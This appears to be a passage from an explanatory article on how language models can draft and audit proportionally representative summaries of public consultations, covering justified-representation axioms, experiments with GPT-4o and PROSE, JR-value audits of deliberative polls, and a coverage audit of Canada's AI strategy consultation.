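The first question, which Fish and colleagues call a discriminative query, is how well a given statement expresses a given person's view. The query DISC(i, α) returns uᵢ(α), participant i's utility for statement α.

The other question is which statement would best serve part of a group. A generative query, GEN(S, r), returns the statement that maximises the r-th highest utility in the group S. Suppose five bus passengers would rate three possible statements from 0 to 6:

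| Statement | Ratings, highest first |
|---|---|
| Put a ramp at every stop | 6, 6, 1, 0, 0 |
| Make the buses easier to board | 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 |
| The bus service should improve | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

If r = 2, the query compares the second-highest rating in each row and returns the request for ramps. If r = 3, it returns the statement about boarding, which has a third-highest rating of 4. If r = 5, it compares only the lowest rating in each row and returns the platitude, as egalitarian welfare would. Unlike this three-statement example, a real query covers every possible statement on the topic.

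### Five statements for 100 people

With 100 participants and five statements, the quota is 20. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the generative query on all 100 people with r = 20, and add the resulting statement to the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who rate this statement highest. Match them to it and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

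To see why the slate satisfies BJR, suppose at least 20 people would all rate some missing statement 5 or higher. At the start of the first round that sets aside any of them, the whole group is still present, so the missing statement's 20th-highest rating is at least 5. The query returns a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, so all 20 people set aside in that round rate their assigned statement 5 or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, and the slate violates BJR only if every member of such a group rates their assigned statement below 5. The same argument works for any threshold.

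In the high-street example, the first four rounds produce three statements for banning cars and one against. The last query then maximises the lowest rating among the remaining 20 people, who have little in common and include the ten in favour of weekend closure. It might return "Listen to local people before changing the high street", from which the council would learn nothing about weekend closure.

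Small minorities are likely to end up in this last round, because earlier rounds go to groups that can fill a quota. The town could fix this by setting r = 10 in the last round and giving the weekend group a statement of its own. This keeps the guarantee, because only a group made up of all 20 remaining people could still object, and BJR is satisfied if just one of them gets a good enough statement.

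### How many people a prompt must cover

The first generative query needs information about every participant, which may not fit in a prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that, in general, the prompts have to grow with the number of participants. With 100 people and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee even basic justified representation (JR) if each generative query covers at most 16 people, no matter how many queries it runs.

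The proof assumes one statement that everyone approves and, for every set of up to 16 people, another that only they approve. A query about any such set can return the narrower statement, because the people in the set like both equally. Five narrower statements leave at least 20 of the 100 people without a statement they approve, even though they all approve the first statement, which no query returned.

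Somewhat longer prompts don't solve the problem. If each query covers an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially, exceeding 10³⁵ for 10,000 participants and ten statements.

These proofs rely on a huge number of statements, each appealing to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else, and real opinions are probably more orderly. Fish and colleagues measure how orderly opinions are with the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of participants in which every subset has some statement that scores above some threshold with exactly that subset. If opinions lie on a line from left to right and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 2. It can't be 3, because no statement could appeal to the two people at the ends but not to the person between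 them. If opinions vary along three such lines instead of one, the VC dimension is 4.

If the VC dimension d is finite, each generative query can use a random sample of participants. The sample size needed is proportional to

k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ)),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The total number of participants does not appear in the formula, so a national consultation needs no longer a prompt than a large city's. To allow for sampling error, the algorithm sets aside slightly less than a quota in each round. With five statements it sets aside 18% of participants each time, and the 10% left at the end are too few to make a valid objection.

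The formula is less helpful for ordinary consultations. The proof uses a sample of 16C · k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ)) people, where C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, generating five statements (k = 5) with d = 4 and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05) would require about 86,000 people per sample. Smaller samples may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### How well GPT-4o answers the queries

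Fish and colleagues tested both queries using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and a survey of 100 US residents about abortion. Participants answered four background questions, summarised their position in three sentences and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

For the discriminative query, the researchers gave the model one participant's written answers and four of their ratings, and had it predict the fifth. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so the model was not just recognising which statements were popular.

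These results are good, but the model had unusually detailed information about each person. Most consultations don't ask people to explain where their beliefs come from or rate a set of examples.

The generative query is harder to evaluate because nobody can calculate the best possible statement. GPT-4o wrote good statements for like-minded people but struggled to identify them. The researchers therefore had it rate how far each participant agreed with 50 points taken from summaries of the survey answers, and used clustering software to group people with similar scores. GPT-4o then drafted statements for these groups, and the researchers used discriminative queries to pick the best draft.

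Grouping people first also produced more specific statements. In an earlier version with GPT-4, statements written for large groups tended to be "milquetoast". But the drafting prompt includes an instruction to omit anything on which members of the group fundamentally disagree. This step can drop a person's unusual reason for holding a common position, even if the slate represents the position itself.

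### What participants thought of the slates

The abortion trial produced five statements from the survey, and a new sample of 100 US residents rated them. Both the survey sample and the new one matched the US population by gender and 2020 vote, but were younger on average. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, using the assignment that best fit their ratings. Of these participants, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one rated it below "well".

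The same people also rated a rival slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the survey responses:

| Measure | Algorithm's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all gave the same statement from the other slate at least a certain rating, but rated their own assigned statements below that level. A group needs 20 members to violate BJR, so both slates passed this limited test. The algorithm's slate did slightly better on every measure, but the rival slate was at a disadvantage because its prompt asked for five different beliefs with broad appeal and didn't mention proportionality.

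The algorithm's slate had three similar statements in favour of legal abortion, one in favour of making it illegal in most cases and one in between. This fits the first sample well. When the researchers sorted those participants by their favourite example statement, about 60 preferred one of two statements that supported legal abortion. Another 17 wanted to restrict it to certain circumstances, 15 wanted it to be illegal, and eight wanted it allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards. No statement on the slate clearly matched the view of those eight.

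The fifth statement, from the last round, would allow abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, but leaves open whether abortion should be legal otherwise. One might expect this vagueness, because the last query has to produce a statement that satisfies everyone left over.

The five people who shared an objection gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be illegal in all cases. The rival slate included that statement and one proposing a time limit. An official would have learned more about the range of opinion from the rival slate, and more about how common the main positions were from the algorithm's slate.

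An earlier pilot, in November 2023, used GPT-4 to summarise opinions about how far chatbots should personalise their answers. In a fresh sample of 100 people, 75 felt that their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 "mostly". The pilot used a different rating scale, so these figures aren't comparable with the 84 in the abortion trial, and participants didn't rate a rival slate. The test was probably also easier, because four of the five statements stressed privacy and none opposed personalisation outright.

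### A word budget and imperfect answers

Boehmer and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to allow for statements of different lengths and for mistakes by the model. Their software, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), needs only participants' texts and a word limit, so users don't have to choose the number of statements in advance. It first looks for statements with very high predicted approval. A statement qualifies if its supporters' combined share of the word budget covers its length. PROSE then sets those supporters aside, and it lowers the required approval when no more statements qualify.

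The researchers noticed that language models tended to rate short, generic statements too highly. PROSE therefore subtracts up to one point from a statement's score if the statement omits the details of what a person wrote.

The guarantee has four error parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | A predicted utility can be wrong by up to β points |
| δ | A generated statement can fall short of the desired utility by up to δ points |
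| γ | It may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have |
| μ | The search may only find the best statement up to a fraction μ of the allowed length |

With perfect answers, β and δ are 0, γ and μ are 1, and the slate satisfies the word-budget version of BJR. With imperfect answers, a group may need to be 1/(γμ) times the usual size before the guarantee protects it. Its members must also all rate some statement missing from the slate at or above a common threshold, which must be more than 2β + δ points higher than any member's rating of their assigned statement.

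For example, suppose β and δ are 1, and γ and μ are 0.8. A group that would normally need 20 members now needs 32, and its members' assigned statements must be more than three points below the threshold. No algorithm can improve on the 2β + δ term, and Boehmer and colleagues show that the size requirement is also close to the best possible.

The parameter β has to cover the worst prediction, not the average one. PROSE uses a scale from 1 to 6, so a single error of 2.5 points makes 2β equal to the whole scale, and the guarantee then protects nobody. One bad prediction would rarely do that much damage in practice. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, the slates were much more proportional than the worst case allows. Still, the number of slates that violated the axiom rose from none in 100 with perfect answers to 45 with β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85. (Utilities in the simulation could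 range from −7.5 to 12.5, so an error of one point was fairly small.)

Boehmer and colleagues then ran PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky. They compared it with four baselines. The scores show how well people's assigned statements captured their views, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, mainly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
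|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Single prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest average in every column, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. But GPT-4o, rather than people, scored the slates, using a longer prompt that made it reason step by step. The same model had also generated the statements and selected among them.

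The researchers tried to make the judge independent. They tested both scoring prompts on 51 Polis users, comparing predicted scores for statements each user had voted for and against. Each prompt gave higher average scores to the statements the user supported for 84% of users, and the two prompts' results were only weakly correlated (0.13). However, both prompts failed for the same four users, so checking one prompt's results with the other, using the same model, wouldn't have revealed those mistakes.

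Even by this judge's ratings, PROSE's slates were not fully proportional. The researchers sampled 100 alternative statements for each dataset, and between 5% and 19% of them gave some group a valid objection to the way PROSE had matched people to statements. For the baselines, the range was 13% to 68%.

The slates are uneven. The one for Bowling Green has 19 statements, six of them about traffic. Another is "Fund arts education now", whose four words are one person's share of the budget. In the drug reviews, one person's share was two words, and the slate for the obesity drug ends with "Disappointed hope." A word budget can give everyone some space but not enough to say anything useful. The single prompt with everyone's text produced a slate that included a request for accessible transport for elderly and disabled residents, which PROSE's slate lacks. However, the single-prompt slate was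 about 200 words, over the 164-word limit.

PROSE also takes a lot of time and compute to run. Each of the four slates took 31 to 65 minutes to generate and used roughly 10 to 25 million input tokens, for at most 80 participants.

### When predictions are wrong about a minority

The algorithm guarantees proportionality for predicted utilities, which may differ from what people actually think. Suppose 20 of 100 residents want to keep the Mill Road bus stop. They would rate "Keep the Mill Road stop" 6 and "Make the new route more accessible" 1, but the model predicts that they would rate both 5. The algorithm can choose the vaguer accessibility statement, match all 20 residents to it and set them aside. The slate satisfies BJR under the predicted ratings, but a full quota of residents has a valid objection under the true ones.

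A good average score can hide this failure. If predictions were off by 4 points for those 20 people and by 0.16 points for the other 80, the average error would be 0.93, the same as in the abortion survey. That survey shows no such pattern, and the fresh sample's ratings are evidence against a large one there. But predicting who supports legal abortion is probably easier than predicting whether a wheelchair user would accept a general promise of accessibility. Both research teams warn that model bias against particular viewpoints could distort a slate.

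*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found that models made systematic rather than random errors when predicting how people would vote, so running a model several times and taking the majority answer would not correct them. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and error rates for the worst-served group were statistically indistinguishable after one run and five.

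The guarantee in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) covers this problem. The paper studies chatbots that consult simulated members of the public before answering a contentious question. To save time, the method predicts what each simulated person would say and then queries only a few, chosen to represent the rest proportionally. The theory treats opinions as directions, so a smaller angle between a person's opinion and a response means a better fit.

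Suppose some response lies within 20° of every member of a large enough group. If the simulations are perfect, the slate must contain a response within 20° of at least one member. If the simulations can be up to 15° away from the real people, the guarantee weakens to 50°, even if there is no error in predicting what the simulations would say. Kraiczy and colleagues call the distance between simulations and people the fidelity gap, and nobody can measure it without knowing people's true preferences.

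The experiments tested only whether the chosen responses represented the simulated people. One experiment simulated 310 participants in a Remesh session about campus protests. The method satisfied its proportionality axiom less often as the slate grew from three responses to ten. The researchers suspect this is because longer slates have to represent smaller groups, which are more sensitive to prediction errors.

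Identifying a suitable statement may take more work than generating one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) studies how to find a statement that no group has a strong enough claim to veto. With a tolerance of ε, about 1/ε generative queries are enough to produce such a statement with high probability, but identifying which statement qualifies takes at least about 1/ε² queries. For a tolerance of 5%, that is roughly 20 queries compared with 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

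For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify" by having participants vote on the generated slate and on statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a quota of people a valid objection under BJR. Otherwise, they could rerun the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR among the statements people voted on.

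Real votes would expose the mistake about Mill Road if someone had written "Keep the Mill Road stop" and enough people had voted on it. Votes might not help the 22 residents who wanted to keep the high street open, because neither of their two wordings would have the 20 supporters needed to show that the model had left them out.

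## Testing a summary for groups left without representation

A council often gets its summary, a slate of statements, from a consultant or a language model, with no guarantee that it is proportional. The council can still have the slate audited without knowing how it was produced. The auditor only needs an estimate of how well each statement, on the slate or not, represents each participant. The auditor then searches for the largest blocking coalition, a group whose members would all be better represented by the same missing statement than by anything on the slate.

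### The JR value

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, express the result as a single number:

JR value = size of the largest blocking coalition ÷ (n/k)

A slate satisfies justified representation (JR) if its JR value is below 1, and lower is better. In the earlier example of five statements for a car-free high street, the quota is 20. The 22 residents who want to keep the street open would all prefer a statement missing from the slate, so the JR value is 22/20 = 1.1, a violation. If the town replaces one of the five with "Keep the high street open", the largest group still left out is the ten people who want weekend closure, and the value falls to 10/20 = 0.5.

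The number therefore also covers groups smaller than the quota, which JR ignores. A value of 0.5 means that in every group of more than ten residents who agree on a statement, at least one member approves something on the slate.

When participants have graded utilities instead of approvals, each person's utility for the slate W is that of their best statement on it:

vᵢ(W) = the highest uᵢ(s) for any statement s in W

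A group S blocks the slate with a missing statement q if there is some threshold τ for which

uᵢ(q) > τ ≥ vᵢ(W) for every i in S.

De and colleagues also considered adding up each person's utilities for the whole slate, but found that almost any slate then passed. They measure utility by text similarity, and even unrelated texts are a little similar. Eight poor matches at 0.2 each add up to 1.6, which is more than the 1 a person gets from a single perfect match.

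### Computing it

Suppose six bus passengers can put two questions to a panel of experts, so the quota is three. The table shows how well each passenger's interests match the best question on the slate and a missing question about wheelchair spaces:

| Passenger | Best question on the slate | Missing question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
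| 5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but it is enough to try the six numbers in the middle column. For each one, the simple algorithm counts the passengers who are at or below the threshold on the slate and above it on the missing question. At 0.50, these are passengers 4, 5 and 6. At 0.65, passenger 3 joins but passenger 6 drops out, because 0.60 is no longer enough. No threshold gives more than three, so the JR value is 3/3 = 1. This is just enough for a violation, since JR protects groups of exactly quota size. (Passengers 3 to 6 would all prefer the missing question, but no single threshold separates all four pairs of scores.)

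The algorithm repeats this for every missing question and keeps the largest count. With m missing questions and n participants, it takes on the order of m · n² steps.

The faster algorithm sorts the passengers twice, once by each column, and then lowers the threshold once from top to bottom. Passengers join the coalition when the threshold drops below their score for the missing question, and leave when it drops below their score for the slate. In the example, passengers 5, 3 and 4 join in that order. Passenger 3 then leaves just before passenger 6 joins, so the count peaks at three, as before. Each person joins and leaves at most once, so the algorithm doesn't need to recount everyone at each threshold.

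This takes on the order of m · n · log n steps. If 10,000 people each submit a question, that is roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Either version is quick for a few hundred people, but the faster one helps a moderator who wants to compare a hundred draft slates while the experts wait.

### An audit of 12 deliberative-poll sessions

In the deliberative polls that De and colleagues studied, participants talk in groups of about ten and then propose questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only 5 to 15 questions, and a moderator usually picks them. The polls ran on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026).

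The researchers went back to 12 sessions from 2023 and 2024 and compared the moderators' questions with three alternatives. They had GPT-4o write 100 slates for each session from the participants' questions. They also picked out the best of those 100, and used optimisation software to find the set of participants' own questions with the lowest JR value. To estimate how much a participant would like a question, they took the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the question the participant had proposed. The JR values were:

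| Session | Questions submitted | Places | Moderators | Average GPT-4o slate | Best GPT-4o slate | Best extractive slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US democratic reform 1 | 57 | 8 | 0.842 | 0.778 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Reform 2 | 57 | 7 | 0.798 | 0.570 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Reform 3 | 54 | 8 | 1.037 | 0.913 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| Reform 4 | 56 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.701 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Reform 5 | 48 | 7 | 1.021 | 1.018 | 0.583 | 0.438 |
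| Reform 6 | 50 | 7 | 1.680 | 0.545 | 0.280 | 0.420 |
| Reform 7 | 65 | 8 | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.369 | 0.492 |
| Reform 8 | 61 | 8 | 1.049 | 0.744 | 0.393 | 0.525 |
| AI chatbots 1 | 293 | 11 | 2.234 | 1.052 | 0.563 | 0.263 |
| AI chatbots 2 | 272 | 9 | 0.827 | 1.050 | 0.562 | 0.265 |
| AI agents 1 | 164 | 8 | 1.268 | 0.948 | 0.537 | 0.244 |
| AI agents 2 | 175 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.400 | 0.286 |

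The moderators' slates violated JR in six of the 12 sessions. Multiplying each value by the quota gives the size of the blocking coalition. In the third, fifth and eighth reform sessions, the coalitions had seven, seven and eight members against quotas of 6.75, 6.86 and 7.63, so each slate would have passed if its coalition had been one person smaller. The other three violations were more serious. In the first chatbot session, for example, about 60 people could have objected together, when 27 would have been enough.

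Moderators still did better than chance in nine sessions. Slates of randomly chosen questions averaged above 1 in all 12.

The average GPT-4o slate had a lower JR value than the moderators' slate in ten sessions. Two of those wins, in the fifth reform session and the second on AI agents, are well within the margin of error, as is the model's loss in the seventh reform session. That leaves eight clear wins and one clear loss. However, the model's average was above 1 in three sessions, so an organiser who published its first attempt unchecked could easily have left out a group large enough to deserve a question. (GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models may do better.)

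All of the best-of-100 slates satisfied JR. They beat the best extractive slate in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six. Each of the three wins was by one person, for example a largest coalition of two instead of three. In the four larger sessions, on chatbots and agents, the extractive slates won clearly, with largest coalitions of 5 to 8 people, compared with 7 to 17 for the best-of-100 slates. So these results give no reason to think a summary has to be newly written to be representative.

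Finding the best extractive slate is NP-hard, though, and may take too long in a large live session. It is more practical to generate many slates and audit each one. The Stanford platform now includes a tool that does this within minutes and shows moderators which participants' questions are most similar to each question on the slate. Moderators can then tell those participants that their question is being asked in another form.

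### What the JR value can miss

The similarity scores are the weakest part of the audit. De and colleagues tested them on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as having the same meaning or different meanings. With each of three embedding models, a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scored higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings about 87% of the time. The scores can therefore usually be used to identify a rephrased question, but the test doesn't show that they predict which of two different questions a participant would rather hear answered. The researchers say future studies should check this with participants during a deliberation.

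Embeddings can also make opposed stances look similar, as with the replies for and against later buses. If that happened with the high street, an auditor could conclude that the five majority statements represent the 22 opponents quite well, and the JR value would fall from 1.1 to 0.5. This is less of a problem for questions to experts, because one answer can serve people on both sides. For a slate of opinions, the error is dangerous because it makes an unfair summary look fair. Real votes are better evidence where they exist. Otherwise, an auditor could first sort the replies by stance and count a statement from the opposite side as no match.

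The exact JR value also depends on the embedding model. The researchers optimised slates with one model and scored them with another, and every slate still scored below 1. But in the second chatbot session, one slate scored 0.265 with the model used to optimise it and 0.794 with another. The difference between a score of 0.4 and one of 0.5 therefore means little. The researchers didn't report this check for the moderators' slates, so the three narrow violations might disappear with a different embedding model.

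The best GPT-4o slates also have an unfair advantage over the moderators' slates, because the researchers used the JR value to choose them and then to score them. Picking the lowest of 100 scores favours slates that happen to suit the embedding model, whether or not they suit people. The extractive slates have the same advantage, but the moderators made one attempt and never saw a score. The average GPT-4o slate is the fairer comparison. (De and colleagues write that they chose the slate with the "highest JR value", but the results show that they chose low values, which are better.)

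The "best" extractive slates weren't always optimal either. In the eighth reform session, two slates optimised for other embedding models scored 0.393 with the main model, better than the 0.525 scored by the slate optimised for it. The software probably missed the better score because it rounded similarities to steps of 0.01. Using that score turns one of GPT-4o's three wins into a tie.

In the first reform session, the extractive slate and the best GPT-4o slate both scored 0.421, half the moderators' value. Yet one of the extractive slate's eight questions was "How can we change the system to benefit all Americans in their voting right?", which is so broad that an expert could say almost anything. Only the moderators' slate asked how soon any changes to elections would take effect. A moderator might reasonably prefer that question, but the JR value cannot reflect that preference.

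The audit is also limited because it counts only participants' own questions as alternatives. If the 22 residents split 12 to 10 between two wordings, for example, it would report 12/20 = 0.6 instead of 1.1. A violation is therefore a real finding if the utilities are right, but a pass is less conclusive. Auditors can make the test stricter by adding model-written statements to the list of alternatives. This takes little extra computation, because the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

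People can also be left out before the audit begins. The calculation treats each submitted question as a "participant", so it omits anyone who didn't propose one. On the Stanford platform, each group ranks its members' questions and chooses two for the panel, and Gelauff and colleagues explain that the summary tool can use either all the questions or only the top-ranked ones from each group. Suppose 200 people meet in 20 groups of ten, and two people in every group ask about wheelchair access. With eight places the quota is 25, so these 40 people deserve a question. But their questions could miss the top two in every group, and an audit of the top-ranked questions would then find nobody who cared about wheelchair access. Auditing every submitted question is much safer for minorities.

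A slate can have a perfect JR value of 0 without being proportional. The earlier slate that gave 62 residents one statement and 16 residents three has a value of 0 because every resident approves something on it. De and colleagues suggest auditing stronger axioms, such as balanced justified representation, in future work.

### Finding out who lost influence

The JR value reduces the audit to one number, determined by one group. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) proposes a more detailed audit that calculates each participant's influence on the slate.

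The test works like the Method of Equal Shares in reverse. It starts with the finished slate and works out what budgets people would have needed to buy it. Say each statement costs 100 tokens. Only people who approve a statement can pay for it, and they can keep some tokens unspent. But the supporters of a statement left off the slate can't have more than 100 unspent tokens between them, because then they could have bought it.

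For the five majority statements about the high street, the total cost is 500 tokens, so an equal budget would be 5 tokens per resident. One simple method splits the cost of each statement equally among its supporters. It then gives everyone else unspent tokens until they reach the limit or match the largest budget:

| Residents | Spent per person | Unspent per person | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
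| 62 who want a ban | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 22 who want the street kept open | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 who want weekend closure | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 6 who trust the shopkeepers | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The 22 are the only people with less than an equal share. They can't have more than 4.5 tokens each, because together they would then have had enough for a statement of their own. The weekend group also got nothing from the slate, but its ten members would not have had enough for a statement even if each had as many tokens as a majority resident. The budgets are therefore useful when someone complains, because they separate people the slate treated unfairly from people who were too few to get a statement.

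Dividing the equal share by the smallest budget gives 5/4.5, or 1.1 before rounding, the same as the JR value here. Boehmer and colleagues prove that any group more than this many times the usual size is sure to get the representation that the axiom PJR+ requires. PJR+ is a version of proportional justified representation that, like EJR+, requires a group to agree on only one missing statement.

Many different sets of budgets can explain the same slate, so the choice of method matters. The researchers prefer Continuous Phragmén, which lets people earn tokens at a steady rate and spread their spending over the statements they approve. The equal split can make someone who approves everything look unusually powerful, and Continuous Phragmén avoids this. In a simulation, the researchers gave some voters more weight than others and tried to recover those weights from the outcome. The budgets correlated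 strongly (above 0.7) with the true weights in 65% of cases for Continuous Phragmén and 73% for the equal split, so the equal split, which is simpler, may be good enough.

The researchers tried this on real opinions using 75 comments from the Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green. An older summarisation method, latent semantic analysis, picked ten of the comments as a summary. They sorted the comments by topic by hand, and treated each comment as a voter who approves the comments most similar to it. An equal budget is 10/75, or about 0.13 of a statement:

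| Topic | Share of comments | Share of summary | Average budget (Continuous Phragmén) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Education and youth | 9% | 30% | 0.36 |

Ranking these topics by budget gives a sensible order. Comments about traffic flow and several requests for better internet and cable TV also had low individual budgets, so an editor would know to add those topics.

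But the warning about transit is weak. About 16 of the comments were on that topic, enough for two places in the summary if they agreed with one another, and the summary included none of them. Even so, their average budget was only slightly below an equal share. Of the 75 comments, 40 were below that share, so an editor couldn't treat every low budget as an error. The choice of method also made a large difference. A third method, which makes the budgets as equal as possible, gave every comment at least 0.18 and hid the imbalance almost completely. The approvals again came from embeddings, and the researchers noticed some that didn't make sense. One summary of 75 comments shows that the idea can work, but not how often it would mislead an editor.

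### Checking summaries made by clustering

Clustering software can also produce a slate by picking a representative text for each cluster. Standard methods such as k-means minimize the total distance between texts and their representatives, which can be unfair to people who agree closely. Suppose a slate of three must cover 90 replies. Sixty people ask for later buses in almost the same words, while the other 30 write about scattered topics. Adding a second text about buses would barely reduce the total distance, so k-means may give the 60 only one of the three places, when a proportional slate would give them two.

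The JR value wouldn't detect this, since the 60 already have a statement that suits them. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) studies tests that would, adapting PJR+ to distances between texts. If everyone in a group the size of ℓ quotas lies within some distance r of a text missing from the slate, then at least ℓ texts on the slate must each lie within r of someone in the group. The quota in the bus example is 30, so the 60 need two nearby texts but have only one.

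Some slate always meets this standard, but the general method for checking a given slate is too slow for large datasets. A simpler method is practical for a slate of five statements but not for one of 30, because the computation it needs roughly doubles with each added statement.

The researchers therefore propose checking, for each missing text and each ℓ, only the ℓ quotas of people closest to that text, because they have the strongest case for it. This takes on the order of m · n · (log n + k) steps, which is manageable even for large consultations.

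A slate that passes the shortcut can still fail the full test, but every group that the full test protects will have its ℓ texts within 3r instead of r. This is because anyone in the group is at most r from the missing text, the missing text is at most r from its closest supporters, and each of the ℓ texts on the slate is at most r from one of those supporters.

In simulations with up to 100 points on a plane and slates of five, the shortcut was almost as strict as the full test. Depending on the setting, 10% to 49% of random slates passed the full test and 11% to 54% passed the shortcut. The simulations didn't use real texts.

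A factor of three can be a large difference between opinions when cosine similarity is converted into ordinary distance. In the earlier example, "Run the buses later at night" and "Extend the evening bus service" have a similarity of 0.96. If every member of a group is that close to a missing text, the shortcut guarantees them only texts with a similarity of 0.64, which might make a different request. If their similarity to the missing text is 0.8, the guarantee drops to −0.8, which almost any text would satisfy. The shortcut works well for catching unfair slates quickly, but a short slate that passes it should still go through the full test.

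## Measuring how closely a summary covers each submission

A summary can pass a JR audit while omitting the views of dozens of people if they are too few or too divided to fill a quota. Another kind of audit scores each submission separately. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) applies this approach to Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy.

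Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government ministry, ran the consultation for 30 days in October 2025. Its official report, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), records over 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 participants. The consultation asked 26 questions on eight topics. Mahajan audited two of the topics, education and public trust, each of which the official report summarizes in six sentences.

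Mahajan combined each person's answers on a topic into one text, which gave 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 texts came from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics. The audit left out texts that were very short, duplicate, off-topic or in French. Only 71 education texts and 83 trust texts were in French, but without them the audit can't show how well the summaries covered Canada's largest linguistic minority.

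### Who wrote the official summaries

Mahajan attributes the gaps in the summaries to the way language models condense text, but it is unclear how much of the text a model wrote. ISED says models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes, and staff checked the work at several stages. It adds that the report draws on the models' outputs, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly". So models wrote some of the report, but ISED doesn't specify how much or which parts, as Attard-Frost points out in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

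The 12 sentences that Mahajan audited may have come straight from a model, or a civil servant may have written them from a model's list of themes. Mahajan also had no human-written summary of the same submissions for comparison. The audit can therefore find gaps in the summaries, but it can't show that AI caused them.

ISED reports that its system sorted at least 90% of responses correctly, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the ministry didn't explain how it defined success. A 10% error rate would mean about 250 misfiled texts among the 2,496 on education. If those errors fell mostly on people who share a minority view, the summary could miss that view entirely. ISED did look for such views, and outside experts it consulted suggested using reports from the government's AI task force to refine the search for "meaningful minority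 opinions".

Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argued that the apparent agreement was illusory, and Attard-Frost complained that readers can't tell how common the conflicting views were. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found a divided public. The official report acknowledges in a separate section that participants were divided between optimism and scepticism, but its education summary begins, "The respondents had a clear view". Mahajan's audit covers only the six sentences on each topic, not the separate section.

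### The coverage score and the exclusion threshold

A submission's coverage score is its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of participant i's text and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. For example, suppose a summary of the bus consultation consists of "Run the buses later at night" and "Extend the evening bus service". With the embeddings given earlier, "Put a ramp at every stop" has a similarity of 0.36 to the first sentence and 0.48 to the second, so its coverage score is 0.48. The JR audit of deliberative polls used the same calculation to measure how well a slate served each person.

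The summary scores 0.48 even though it doesn't mention ramps at all, so a score at that level doesn't necessarily indicate partial coverage. Raw scores are hard to interpret because embedding models differ in the scores they give unrelated texts. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports that with many models, random pairs of texts typically score between 0.4 and 0.7.

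Mahajan therefore used a relative threshold. A person counts as "excluded" if

c(i) < c̄ − σ,

where c̄ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. On education, the average was 0.51 and the threshold 0.39. On trust, they were 0.53 and 0.42. In the first version of the study, from April 2026, this rule excluded 421 people (16.9%) on education and 422 (15.3%) on trust.

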